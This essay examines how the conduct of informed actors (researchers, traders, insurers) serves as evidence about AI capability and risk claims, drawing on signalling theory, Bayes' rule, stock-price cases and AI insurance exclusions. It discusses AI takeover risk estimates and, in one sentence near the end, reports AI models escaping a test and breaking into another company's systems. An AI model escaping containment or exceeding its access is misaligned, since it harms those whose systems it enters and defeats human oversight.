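# What the conduct of informed actors shows about claims of AI capability and AI risk

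## What an action can show that a statement cannot

Outsiders can rarely check claims about artificial intelligence. Some claims are about capability, meaning what work a system can do or soon will, and others are about risk, meaning what harm a system could cause, up to and including the end of human control over events. The evidence may be held inside a company or concern something that hasn't happened yet, so outsiders judge a claim indirectly, by whether the people who know most about it, and would lose most by getting it wrong, act as if it were true. Economists and game theorists worked out much of the logic of this test decades before modern AI, usually with job applicants and traders as examples, and most of it applies to AI unchanged.

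The AI researcher Paul Christiano is a useful first case because his words and conduct seem to conflict. He co-created reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots using people's ratings of their answers. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He was joining OpenAI's board in September 2026 when he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

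His estimates then rose. On November 10 he told an audience in Toronto that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident" (Gibbs 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). In an interview published within a week, he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer 10% than 1% (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). September's figure was for "loss of control" and November's for "takeover", so the two may not measure quite the same thing. He also wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms for now, because their security was too weak to prevent theft of the results (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He gave these views as a private citizen and remained on the board.

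Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, argued that Christiano's actions undermine his theory. Wilkins asked why researchers like Christiano, if they really believed their company's products could wipe out humanity, wouldn't spend every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls". Wilkins carelessly opened with coin-toss odds of a takeover "over the next year or so", when Christiano had given those odds for a world where developers build as fast as they can, in the easiest way they can. But the argument doesn't depend on that error, because a 10% chance of catastrophe within a year would also seem to call for drastic action.

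Wilkins is treating Christiano as an *informed actor*, meaning a person or organisation that knows more than most about a claim, or has strong reason and the means to find out whether it is true. A bank that starts out knowing little about AI can qualify in the second way, because it may have money at stake and staff to investigate. Wilkins also attributes a *revealed belief* to Christiano, meaning a belief inferred from what someone does rather than what they say, and trusts it over the stated one.

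People act on what they want as well as what they believe. Someone who carries an umbrella may think rain is likely, or may think it unlikely but hate getting wet. To infer the person's forecast from the umbrella, an observer has to assume something about what the person wants and what else they could have done. Wilkins, for example, assumes that a frightened person would attack the machinery.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

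The case for preferring conduct to words starts from *cheap talk*, a statement that brings the speaker no direct gain or loss, whether it is true or false. Cheap talk can still carry information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed sender who sends a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval the truth lies in. In the most informative equilibrium, the receiver learns more when the two parties want more similar things.

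The public can sometimes believe an expert's vague statements even when it can't believe exact ones. Suppose a danger can sit anywhere from 0 to 100 on some scale, every level equally likely, and only an expert can see where. The public wants its response to match the danger, but the expert wants a response 10 points stronger. If the public took the expert's numbers at face value, the expert would add 10 to each, the public would catch on and subtract 10, and the expert would add more. The public therefore can't rely on exact numbers, but it can rely on two vague messages, "below 30" and "above 30". It responds to each at the middle of the range, which is 15 for the first and 65 for the second. An expert who sees a danger of 20 wants a response of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, and so has no reason to lie. The dividing line is 30 because an expert who sees a danger of exactly 30 wants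 a response of 40, halfway between the two. If the expert instead wants a response 25 points stronger, the public can't believe even vague messages and learns nothing from them.

How far to trust a statement about AI depends a good deal on what the speaker wants the listener to do. A company raising money benefits if investors think its model is powerful. A safety researcher may want the public to be somewhat more alarmed than it would choose to be. In that case, the researcher's claim that the risk is serious is more believable than a claim that it is 10% rather than 4%.

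A *costly signal* is an act that would be too costly for someone who lacked the belief or quality it suggests. The standard account is *Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973), in which an employer cannot tell less productive workers, who are worth 1 to the employer, from more productive workers, who are worth 2. Education adds nothing to anyone's output in the example, but *y* units of it cost a less productive worker *y*, in effort as well as money, and a more productive worker only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold *y\** and 1 to everyone else.

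Less productive workers will not study if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, which is true when the threshold *y\** is above 1. More productive workers will study if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, which is true when the threshold is below 2. If the threshold is 1.5, for example, a less productive worker who studied would end up with 0.5 instead of the 1 they get without studying, while a more productive worker who studies ends up with 1.25. Only the more productive workers study, so the employer's guess is always right. If the threshold is 0.5, studying is worthwhile for everyone, and the employer can learn nothing from a certificate.

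An act is credible evidence of a quality when it demands a greater sacrifice from people who lack that quality. As Spence points out, if the sacrifice is the same for everyone, everyone makes the same choice. Christiano's appointment shows why a large sacrifice is not enough. He also advises the US government's centre for AI standards, and the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would recuse himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all evaluations of AI models. For someone with his career, that is probably a real sacrifice. But either a worried or an unworried person might make it, and if anything a worried person would miss the evaluation work more, so its size is little evidence of what he believes.

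Spence also argues in his paper that people can signal something without intending to. Students may simply want the better wage, but the employer still learns from their choice. He adds that reputation can make a statement credible even when making it requires no sacrifice, because someone who expects to address the same audience repeatedly has a reason to report accurately now. A researcher who publishes numerical forecasts under his own name therefore puts some of his reputation at risk.

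### What an act does to the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, turns all this into arithmetic. It is simplest in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4: one chance that the claim is true for every four that it is false. The rule is then

odds after the act = odds before the act × likelihood ratio

where the *likelihood ratio* is how probable the act is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false.

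An informed actor might perform an act 60% of the time if a claim were true and 15% of the time if it were false, a likelihood ratio of 60/15, or 4. If the claim initially had a 20% chance of being true, seeing the act would raise its odds from 1:4 to 1:1, and its probability to 50%. Equivalently, among 1,000 such claims, 200 would be true and 800 false. The actor would perform the act for 120 of the true claims (60% of 200) and 120 of the false ones (15% of 800), so half of the claims followed by the act would be true.

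Small changes to the story move the answer a long way:

| What the observer sees | Likelihood ratio | The claim goes from 20% to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The actor acts | 60/15 = 4 | 50% |
| The actor does nothing | 40/85 = 0.47 | about 10% |
| The actor acts, but publicity makes the act 45% likely even if the claim is false | 60/45 = 1.33 | 25% |
| The actor acts, and a second actor copies the first | 4 × 1 = 4 | 50% |
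| Two actors act, each on separate knowledge | 4 × 4 = 16 | 80% |

The publicity row describes a common situation with AI. The actor is as sincere as before, and someone who believed the claim would be just as likely to act. But many people who don't believe it would now act too, so the action provides much less evidence. The copier's action adds no evidence because a copier would have done the same whether the claim was true or false. An observer who mistakes the copier for an independent witness becomes 80% confident in the claim when the evidence supports 50%.

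Inaction is also evidence, though people tend to forget this when they collect examples of dramatic behaviour. If an act would raise the odds that a claim is true, then failing to act must lower them, at least a little.

What an act can show is also limited by what the actor knows. If the actor comes to believe the claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, and acts on that belief three times in four but never acts without it, this would produce the 60% and 15%. The ratio of 4 between them is the same as the ratio of 80% to 20% in the actor's beliefs. As long as the truth of the claim affects the act only through what the actor believes, the ratio cannot be higher than that, however sincere the actor or expensive the act. A man who sells his house because he expects the world to end shows that he is sincere, but the sale is almost no evidence that the world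 will end unless he had some way of knowing.

Wilkins's argument also needs a likelihood ratio, here about whether Christiano means what he says. The board seat counts against him only if people who thought the risk grave would be much less likely to accept it than people who didn't. That looks doubtful. Christiano's stated reason for joining was that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion, and the seat put him on the committee that oversees safety and security across the company. It is one of the few jobs that an expert worried about the risk might especially want. Someone who wasn't worried might also accept it, for the standing or the interest of the work, so the ratio is probably near 1 and the seat is weak evidence either way.

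Events at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, make it even harder to say what someone who believes in the risk would do. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned in September 2026 over what he saw as a threat to humanity. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above one in ten, but stayed. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* described this as a trap rather than hypocrisy. According to the article, everyone involved seems to think the risk is real, but nobody thinks they can stop alone, because whoever is least worried would then take the lead. Even if that reasoning is wrong, it may still influence people's decisions, and if it does, staying is only weak evidence that they don't believe in the risk.

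### How a price can carry private information

Markets offer a way to learn from informed actors without knowing who they are. Suppose a contract pays $1 if some claim about AI proves true and nothing otherwise. It trades at 20 cents, which means roughly that traders give the claim a 20% chance. An engineer who has seen unpublished test results thinks the chance is 50%, so each contract is worth 50 cents to her on average, and she buys. Once she has bought from everyone willing to sell at 20 cents, she has to pay 25, then 30. She has a reason to keep buying until the price nears 50 cents or she runs out of money or nerve. Anyone who then looks at the price learns something of what she knows, though not how she knows it. She had no wish to tell them and would rather have kept the price down, since each rise makes her next contract more expensive.

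Those trades require someone to sell to a buyer who knows more. Some sellers need cash, some are offsetting a risk they carry elsewhere, and some honestly disagree with the buyer. In effect, the engineer's profits from trading with them pay for the engineer's research. If prices already reflected everything anyone knew, nobody could profit from finding out more, so nobody would pay to do it. Prices therefore have to lag somewhat behind what the best-informed traders know.

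Share prices are harder to interpret than the contract. A share is a stake in a company's future profits, so a claim about AI moves the price only as far as it changes what traders expect those profits to be. The price can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a rise in interest rates. And the people who know most may be unable to trade, because many countries forbid insiders to trade on confidential information.

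Prices can also mislead because of who is trading and why. A *thin market* has so little money or so few traders that one trade can move the price. *Manipulation* is trading or acting in order to change what observers believe. A rich enthusiast who buys the contract until it reaches 50 cents, in order to make a headline, produces the same price as the engineer did.

### Five questions to put to any act

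Each way in which the inference can fail suggests something to ask before leaning on it:

1. What did the actor know?
2. What was at stake for them on this particular claim?
3. Was the act open to them?
4. What else would explain it?
5. Did they decide independently?

Knowledge comes first because it limits how large the likelihood ratio can be. The *stake* is what the actor gains or loses depending on whether this particular claim is true. A fund with billions in AI shares has a large stake in AI profits but perhaps none in whether a given model can design a weapon. The act must also have been open to the actor. An investor who is barred from trading won't trade whether the claim is true or false, so the absence of a trade is not evidence about the claim.

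In practice, alternative explanations for an act probably weaken AI claims the most. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) examined layoffs that companies credited to AI and found other causes each time. Such layoffs look like strong evidence of capability because executives who can see the technology at work in their own firm have staked the firm's output on it. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, credited AI, but Block had more than tripled its headcount during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap also named AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs in April, but an activist investor had campaigned for lower costs, and 150 of the jobs were in its augmented reality division, which is not the pattern one would expect if AI were replacing programmers. In a survey they cite, 59%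 of US hiring managers admitted to playing up AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because people react better to it than to financial trouble.

Narayanan and Kapoor also found evidence in New York's mass-layoff filings, where the same employers had less reason to boast. Since March 2025 the form has included a box to tick if AI played a part. More than 160 companies filed in the first full year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026 one had, the coffee company Nespresso, and its filing covered 46 of roughly 25,000 dismissed workers. The form is imperfect evidence, since a company might leave the box blank to avoid attention, but it suggests that the memos' claims about AI were mostly empty talk and that the layoffs had other causes.

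None of this shows that AI was doing little in those firms. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that layoffs are the wrong place to look for AI's effect on jobs, since research finds that it shows up as slower hiring. In another survey they cite, of more than 1,000 executives worldwide, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while 2% had made them because of AI already in use. Cuts made in anticipation reveal what executives believe AI will do, often before they have tried it.

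Some of those executives may also have been watching one another. *Herding* is acting because others have acted, as the copier in the table does, but repeated across an industry. It can be sensible, since a manager who thinks rivals know something may do well to follow them. But an observer learns little more from many such acts than from the first few.

Christiano's board seat is weak evidence by most of the five criteria. He knows a great deal about AI systems, but the claim concerns an event that nobody has seen, and he describes his percentages as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. His stake in the claim is very large, but it barely depends on the seat, since a takeover would affect him whether or not he was on the board. He could never have ripped out the wires, because he is one member of the foundation's board and a non-voting observer on the company's. His alarm is also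 not wholly independent of his colleagues', since he cites a post by OpenAI's chief scientist on the dangers of AI that rapidly improves itself. A decision by his committee to hold back a profitable model would be much better evidence, because a committee that thought the danger slight would have little reason to give up the profit.

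## Two share prices that pointed to hidden facts: the hydrogen bomb and the Challenger accident

Nobody yet knows whether Christiano is right about AI, so his case can't show whether conduct is a reliable guide to hidden facts. Two older cases can help, because the truth later came out. In both, outsiders could compare the share prices of a few companies to see which one had moved differently from the rest.

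### The lithium shares

In the early 1950s, Armen Alchian was an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. He wanted to know what material fuelled the new hydrogen bomb, but his colleague Herman Kahn refused to tell him. Alchian went to the library, found a government yearbook that listed the producers of each candidate metal, and asked a stockbroker for their share prices. One price, that of the Lithium Corporation of America, had shot up. Alchian circulated a memo about his finding, and RAND's head soon told him to withdraw it.

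The memo is lost, but Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, rebuilt the exercise from newspaper price lists. His version is an *event study*, which compares price changes around dated events with price changes at other times. He took the event to be Castle Bravo, the explosion at Bikini Atoll on March 1, 1954, which was the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with solid lithium fuel. For each metal that Alchian remembered suspecting, Newhard followed one producer:

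| Company | Metal | Dec 31, 1953 | Feb 26, 1954 (last trading day before the test) | Dec 30, 1954 | Change over 1954 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lithium Corp. | lithium | $5.125 | $8.875 | $28.75 | +461% |
| Beryllium Corp. | beryllium | $24.75 | $27.25 | $40.50 | +64% |
| American Smelting | thallium | $28.00 | $28.625 | $45.00 | +61% |
| Metal Hydrides | thorium | $14.50 | $12.75 | $23.50 | +62% |

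Lithium Corp.'s share price rose 73% in the two months before the test. It barely moved for several days afterwards, while reporters still thought the military had set off an ordinary atomic bomb, and then climbed to $13.125 on March 23. Anyone comparing the four companies' share prices would have correctly picked lithium as the bomb's fuel.

The fact may no longer have been hidden. Newhard's own timeline includes a *Wall Street Journal* article of January 28, 1954, a month before the Castle Bravo test, which called lithium "the key in making a new top-secret hydrogen bomb" and named its three main producers, including Lithium Corp. Newhard replies that the fuel differed from test to test, so investors couldn't have known what Castle Bravo would use. But to buy the shares, they only had to believe that the weapons programme needed lithium. The shares rose 49% in January, and the monthly figures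 don't show how much of that rise came before the article.

Alchian's recollections don't settle the matter, because they don't match the share prices. He remembered the shares rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, and writing his memo in January, before the test. The shares actually ended December at $5.125 and didn't reach $13 until three weeks after the test. Either he saw a much smaller rise than he remembered, or he wrote the memo after the *Journal* had already published the answer.

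Ordinary business growth could also have raised the company's share price. In November 1953 it reported nine-month profits of $113,071, up from $16,446 a year earlier, and its president said in March that industrial use of lithium, in products such as grease and ceramics, had grown about tenfold since 1946. Newhard thinks this growth was too steady to explain such a sudden jump, which is reasonable for the early months of 1954 but less convincing for the 461% rise over the whole year. He could have learned more by including Foote Mineral, another listed lithium producer, in his comparison. If its shares hadn't risen too, the cause was probably particular to Lithium Corp.

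### The booster maker's shares

The evidence from the space shuttle Challenger is much more precise. The shuttle broke apart at 11:39 a.m. on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven, and the Dow Jones newswire carried the news eight minutes later. Four large listed companies had supplied the main parts and services. Rockwell made the shuttle itself and its main engines, Martin Marietta the external fuel tank, and Morton Thiokol the two booster rockets, while Lockheed managed ground support. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, followed their shares trade by trade:

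| Company | Share of sales from NASA | Price change, 11:30 a.m. to 1 p.m. | Return on the day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morton Thiokol | 18.2% | −7.7% | −11.86% |
| Martin Marietta | 11.0% | −6.7% | −3.25% |
| Rockwell | 11.9% | −4.3% | −2.48% |
| Lockheed | 8.5% | −4.8% | −2.14% |

Thiokol's fall was more than six standard deviations from its average daily return over the previous three months. The other companies' falls were all less than two standard deviations from their own averages. On June 9 a presidential commission blamed the accident on rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of Thiokol's boosters and had lost their resilience in the cold.

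Maloney and Mulherin argue that traders identified the guilty firm within minutes. The New York Stock Exchange halted trading in Thiokol from 11:52 to 12:44 because sell orders far exceeded buy orders, while the other three companies kept trading. The halt is some evidence for their view, but the prices suggest that traders took longer to decide. During the halt Martin Marietta fell as much as 8.5%, and at 1 p.m. it was still down almost as much as Thiokol. The other three recovered only during the afternoon, while Thiokol kept falling.

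Traders were a few days ahead of the press and more than four months ahead of the commission. The morning after the accident, the *New York Times* reported fears of a leak in the fuel tank, which Martin Marietta had made. The commission later found nothing abnormal there, according to CBS News. By January 31 the newswire was reporting that experts were looking at the boosters, and by February 3 the *Times* was reporting that Thiokol was under the closest scrutiny.

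### How the information could have reached the price

Many people knew about the problem with the O-ring seals before the accident. A NASA analyst had warned about them in July 1985, Thiokol had asked an engineering conference for help with them that autumn, and its engineers had argued against launching in the cold. Some of these people could have sold shares, or told someone who did. Maloney and Mulherin searched a database of insider trades and found none by Thiokol's insiders on the day of the accident. The closest in time was a divisional officer's sale of 5,000 shares on February 24. The search couldn't rule out insider selling, because the law required only senior people to report their trades, and most of the people who understood the O-rings were engineers and junior managers.

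If insiders did sell, they made very little from it. Investors sold about $1.95 million of Thiokol shares between the accident and the halt, and together they avoided only $113,575 in losses. Someone who knew that the other three companies were not at fault could have bought their shares as prices fell, but would have made only about 0.5% by the end of the day, less than the general rise in the market. No one had bet on a disaster beforehand either. Maloney and Mulherin found no unusual trading in Thiokol around earlier launches, and no short sales (bets on a falling price) on the morning of this one.

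They suggest that traders on the exchange floor may have worked out the answer, perhaps by noticing who was selling or by telephoning rocket engineers. They couldn't establish that any of this happened, and they say they don't know how the information got into the share price.

Traders may not have needed secret information to blame the boosters. The investment manager Steven Grey, in Advisor Perspectives' *Which Crowd* (2013), called the boosters an obvious suspect because they produce enormous heat and thrust and work only during lift-off, when Challenger was lost. A trader watching television could have made that guess. It would have been correct, but the share price would then have reflected only what an attentive viewer could work out.

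Perhaps traders weren't blaming anyone. *Crowds and market caps*, by the economist John Quiggin (writing as John Q, 2005), pointed out that grounding the shuttle would hurt a rocket specialist more than three big diversified companies, whatever caused the accident. Dependence on NASA clearly mattered somewhat, since *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency* (Frederick, Blose and colleagues, 1996) found that only contractors with more than 5% of their revenue from the agency suffered from the general sell-off. But Maloney and Mulherin calculate that Thiokol's greater dependence would explain a fall of about 4.5%, not 12%. And at least one analyst at the time, quoted in NZPA's *Huge money loss feared*, thought Lockheed might suffer most, because it would have fewer shuttles to prepare.

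*Efficient markets and Challenger* (2016), a post on the blog Information Transfer Economics, makes a more technical version of the objection. It simulates one shock hitting all four companies and produces a similar pattern without assuming that anyone knew the cause. The simulation does assume that Thiokol's shares react more strongly to any shock because they had been rising faster, yet their ordinary daily swings were barely larger than Martin Marietta's or Rockwell's.

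Maloney and Mulherin also argue that the $200 million Thiokol lost in market value that day roughly matches what the blame eventually cost it. This argument is weaker than it looks, because about $150 million of their estimate of that cost is profit Thiokol might have made on a new generation of boosters if it hadn't dropped out of the bidding. Grey notes that Lockheed won that contract and ran into so much trouble that NASA went back to Thiokol in 1991 for 142 more rocket motors.

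### The same fall with a different culprit

A second shuttle accident, in 2003, provided another test of whether share prices can point to hidden facts. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on Saturday, February 1. During the launch, a piece of foam weighing about 1.67 pounds had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Holland & Hart's *Legal Liabilities Arising From The Columbia Disaster* gives the impact speed as 400 to 600 miles an hour. Lockheed Martin made the tank, and acknowledged that August that the official inquiry had connected some of the causes to its work (Lockheed Martin, 2003).

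Traders had the weekend to think, and early press reports such as Fox News' *Contractors in the spotlight after NASA shuttle disaster* already named the foam as the main suspected cause. Yet on Monday shares in Alliant Techsystems, which by then owned Thiokol and made the boosters, fell 11.6%, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL. Lockheed fell 2.9% and Boeing, the other large contractor, fell 1.5%. The boosters had nothing to do with the accident, as they had dropped away soon after launch, more than two weeks before Columbia broke up.

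After Columbia, an observer who followed the Challenger example and blamed the company whose shares fell most would therefore have blamed the wrong one. James Surowiecki, whose book *The Wisdom of Crowds* had made the Challenger story famous, conceded in a comment under John Q's article that the market had made "the absolutely wrong call" on Columbia. He attributed the mistake to herding, with traders relying on what they remembered of Challenger.

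There is a kinder explanation, which is that traders were estimating lost business rather than assigning blame. *Shuttle disaster affects aerospace stocks* (2003) reported that the bank Credit Suisse First Boston had downgraded Alliant over the likely consequences of the accident. The shuttle brought in about 18% of Alliant's revenue but less than 3% of Lockheed's, so even a Lockheed that lost all its shuttle work would have lost little of its value. (Even as a forecast of lost business, the fall may have been too large. Aviation Week's *What's Ahead in Aerospace* later put the booster programme's revenue at about $100 million a quarter, only slightly down on the year before.)

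This explanation defends the traders of 2003 but weakens the case that traders in 1986 had identified the cause. Thiokol, which got 18% of its sales from NASA, fell 11.9% after its part caused the Challenger accident. Alliant depended on the shuttle about as much and fell 11.6% after Columbia, though its part was not to blame. If a booster maker's shares fall by about 12% whether or not its boosters caused the accident, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the fall is almost no evidence that they did. Two accidents are too few to establish that pattern. Memories of Challenger may have made the 2003 fall larger, and traders in 2003 also knew that an accident could ground the fleet for two years or more. Still, Columbia makes the Challenger price look like much weaker evidence than Maloney and Mulherin take it to be.

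### Why the successes are the ones people tell

*The Wisdom of Crowds* covers Challenger in several pages near the start and Columbia in a note at the back. *Common Sense* (Shermer, 2004), a magazine column based on the book, has two paragraphs on Challenger and one sentence on Columbia. Neither writer hid the market's failure with Columbia, but a reader is likely to remember only its success with Challenger.

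Suppose that share prices contained no information about blame, and that after each of 20 accidents someone checked which of four contractors' shares had fallen furthest. By luck alone, it would be the guilty firm's in about five cases, so a report of only those five would not be evidence that share prices reveal blame. A success in a single accident chosen in advance would be some evidence. It would be certain if prices always identified the guilty firm and would have a one in four chance if they contained no information, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. If the writer searched for a success and would have found one whether or not prices contained information, the ratio is 1.

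Newhard knew that the answer was lithium before he looked up any share prices, and Maloney and Mulherin knew that the boosters had failed. That doesn't make their figures wrong, but it means that neither study shows how often the method works. To find that out, researchers have to examine every case of some kind, including those where the method fails. Maloney and Mark Mitchell had earlier studied airline crashes, and Maloney and Mulherin cite that work as further evidence that the stock market is good at detecting fault. Because it covers many crashes, that work is a better basis for the claim than either the hydrogen bomb or the Challenger case.

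Both cases also offered unusually favourable conditions for inferring a hidden fact from share prices. There were only four candidate answers, so an outsider could quickly check them all. At least one company's profits depended heavily on the answer. Lithium Corp. had sales of just $2.3 million in 1953, and Newhard left out Westinghouse, Monsanto and DuPont because one metal could hardly move the shares of companies that size. Thiokol also had many traders, with 1.74 million shares changing hands on the day of the accident. It is less clear that Lithium Corp. did, because it was a small company whose shares traded outside the main exchanges. If its market was thin, a few enthusiastic buyers could have produced much of the rise.

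Claims about AI rarely have all of these advantages. For instance, the question of how soon AI could do most office work has no shortlist of four answers. The company with the best evidence may also be privately held or, like Google, earn most of its money from something else.

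## Insurers that exclude AI from their policies

Insurers have a more direct stake in AI's failures than most shareholders do. Someone who owns Google shares gains or loses on the whole business, but a company that insures a hospital against lawsuits may have to pay when the hospital's AI system misreads a scan. Since 2025, dozens of American insurers have asked regulators for permission to use AI *exclusions*. An exclusion is a clause that says the insurer won't pay for a named kind of loss. Insurers turn down business for several reasons, some of which have little to do with how much harm they expect, so these requests don't by themselves show that insurers judge AI to be dangerous.

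### How an insurer decides

A premium has to cover the insurer's expected loss (what it will pay out on average), its expenses, and a charge for the risk that claims far exceed the average. The insurer needs this charge because it must hold capital for bad years, and investors want a return on that capital.

Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of an AI error that would cost them $100,000, and each wants to insure against it. The expected loss is $1,000 per policy, and expenses add $200. The insurer wants to be able to pay every claim in at least 499 years out of 500, and its investors want a 10% annual return on their capital. If the errors are independent, about 100 firms will claim in a typical year, and very rarely more than 130. The insurer then needs a little under $3 million of capital, and paying investors for it adds about $30 to each premium.

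Now suppose every firm uses the same AI model, and the 1% is the chance of a flaw that hits all of them at once. The expected loss is the same, but in the bad year the insurer owes $1 billion. It needs about $900 million of capital on top of the premiums, which adds $9,000 to each premium.

An insurer that is unsure how likely a claim is also has to prepare for more claims, even when the errors are unrelated. It might think that the yearly chance is probably 0.5%, with one chance in ten that it is really 5.5%. The average is still 1%, but the insurer has to be ready for about 600 claims, instead of 130 if it knew the chance was 1%.

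| What the insurer believes | Expected loss per policy | Capital needed | Premium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% chance, errors unrelated | $1,000 | about $3 million | about $1,230 |
| Probably 0.5% but perhaps 5.5%, errors unrelated | $1,000 | about $45 million | about $1,650 |
| 1% chance that one flaw hits every firm | $1,000 | about $900 million | about $10,200 |

Few firms would pay $10,200 a year to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100,000, so the insurer in the last row will probably exclude the risk. But each firm is in no more danger than in the first row. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon drew the same distinction in The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. He said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's mistake.

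Hurricanes also produce linked claims, and insurers manage them by passing some of the risk to reinsurers, which insure other insurers. Reinsurers can spread their risk across storms in Florida and earthquakes in Japan because one doesn't cause the other. That works less well for AI if firms in both places depend on the same few models.

### Asking for an exclusion and using it

American insurers usually file new policy wording with state commissioners before using it. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had filed to exclude AI risks from corporate policies. AIG told regulators in Illinois that generative AI (systems that produce content such as text, images and code) was a wide-ranging technology and that claims would probably increase. Berkley's clause was broader and excluded any claim over the "actual or alleged use" of AI.

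Standard wording for AI exclusions followed in January 2026 from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), the part of the data company Verisk that drafts the forms on which most American general liability policies are based. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report in *The Information* that commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI by April. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed in 2026, and names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the companies seeking exclusions. The approval rate measures commissioners' decisions rather than insurers', and it is hard to interpret without knowing how often commissioners approve other exclusions.

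An insurer that has permission to exclude AI may not do so. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them (Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026)). In September, most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI and the market had no clear standard, according to Rosanes's *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026). A policy that doesn't mention AI generally covers AI losses by default, which lawyers call "silent AI". In December, Lyons wrote in *Arising Out of AI?* (2026) that this silence was ending, but he still described the ISO forms as optional.

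Counting exclusions could also miss insurers that reduce AI coverage in other ways. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* warns that some are narrowing definitions or changing their application questions instead, so a customer may discover the gap in coverage only after making a claim.

One of CSIS's figures makes insurers' retreat from AI look more advanced than it is. CSIS reproduces a grid of 14 kinds of AI loss and eight kinds of corporate insurance, in which 90 of the 112 cells are marked "Excluded". But a firm doesn't need its employment policy to cover a data breach if its cyber policy already does. A similar grid of losses that don't involve AI would probably be mostly "Excluded" too. The number of AI losses that no policy will cover matters more, and CSIS says only that there are some.

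Filing an AI exclusion takes an insurer only some paperwork. The insurer keeps all its customers and can decide later whether to use the exclusion. Using it is more expensive, because customers may leave. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expected insurers to quickly adopt some form of AI exclusion, but that aggressive ones could make a policy less attractive when AI is part of every business. She thought some insurers might prefer to cover the risk and charge extra.

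### How many separate decisions the filings represent

McMullin also called the ISO forms "the spark" of the boom in exclusions. If she is right, the 60 or more filings reflect far fewer than 60 separate judgements about AI.

This greatly affects how much evidence the filings provide. Suppose an insurer is 60% likely to file if AI losses will be heavy and 50% likely to file if they won't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Sixty independent filings would then multiply the odds of heavy losses by about 56,000. If the insurers filed only because ISO had drafted a form, their filings would add no evidence beyond ISO's own decision. The second case is probably much closer to the truth. Berkley wrote its own, broader clause, so its filing is more independent than most.

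An insurer can also have good reason to copy its rivals' AI exclusions without forming any view of AI. If the others exclude AI and it doesn't, the firms with the least reliable systems will come to it for cover.

On July 10, 2026, Verisk confirmed that it was drafting another shared form, with exclusions for agentic AI, meaning systems that act on their own over many steps. Eleven days later OpenAI acknowledged that its own models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In November 2025, Anthropic had disclosed a spying campaign that relied on AI agents, so anyone who followed the news could already have seen the need for such a clause. Verisk's timing is therefore weak evidence that insurers knew something the public didn't.

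### The nine criteria of insurability

The industry has had a standard test for new risks since 1982, when Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applied them to generative AI. By CSIS's count, generative AI failed three criteria, had difficulty with five and passed one:

| Criterion | What it asks | The assessment of generative AI |
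| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomness | Do losses happen by chance? | Hard to tell without systematic checks on the systems |
| Maximum possible loss | Could insurers survive the worst event? | Fails: faulty or malicious AI-written code could cause massive disruption |
| Average loss | Is the usual claim a manageable size? | Fails: fines and damage to reputations could be large |
| Loss frequency | Do losses happen often enough to estimate? | Too little data now, but probably enough in the medium term |
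| Information asymmetry | Does the insurer know about as much as the customer? | Fails: insurers struggle to verify how firms manage AI |
| Adequate premiums | Can customers afford a price that covers the risk? | Difficult for smaller businesses |
| Acceptable coverage limits | Will insurers offer enough cover? | They may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Is the cover consistent with social norms? | Harmful or biased content raises ethical problems |
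| Legal permissibility | Is it clear what the law allows? | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

(CSIS's list of key judgements names loss frequency as a failure in place of average loss, but this seems to be a slip. Its own discussion, like the Geneva Association's summary, names the three in the table.)

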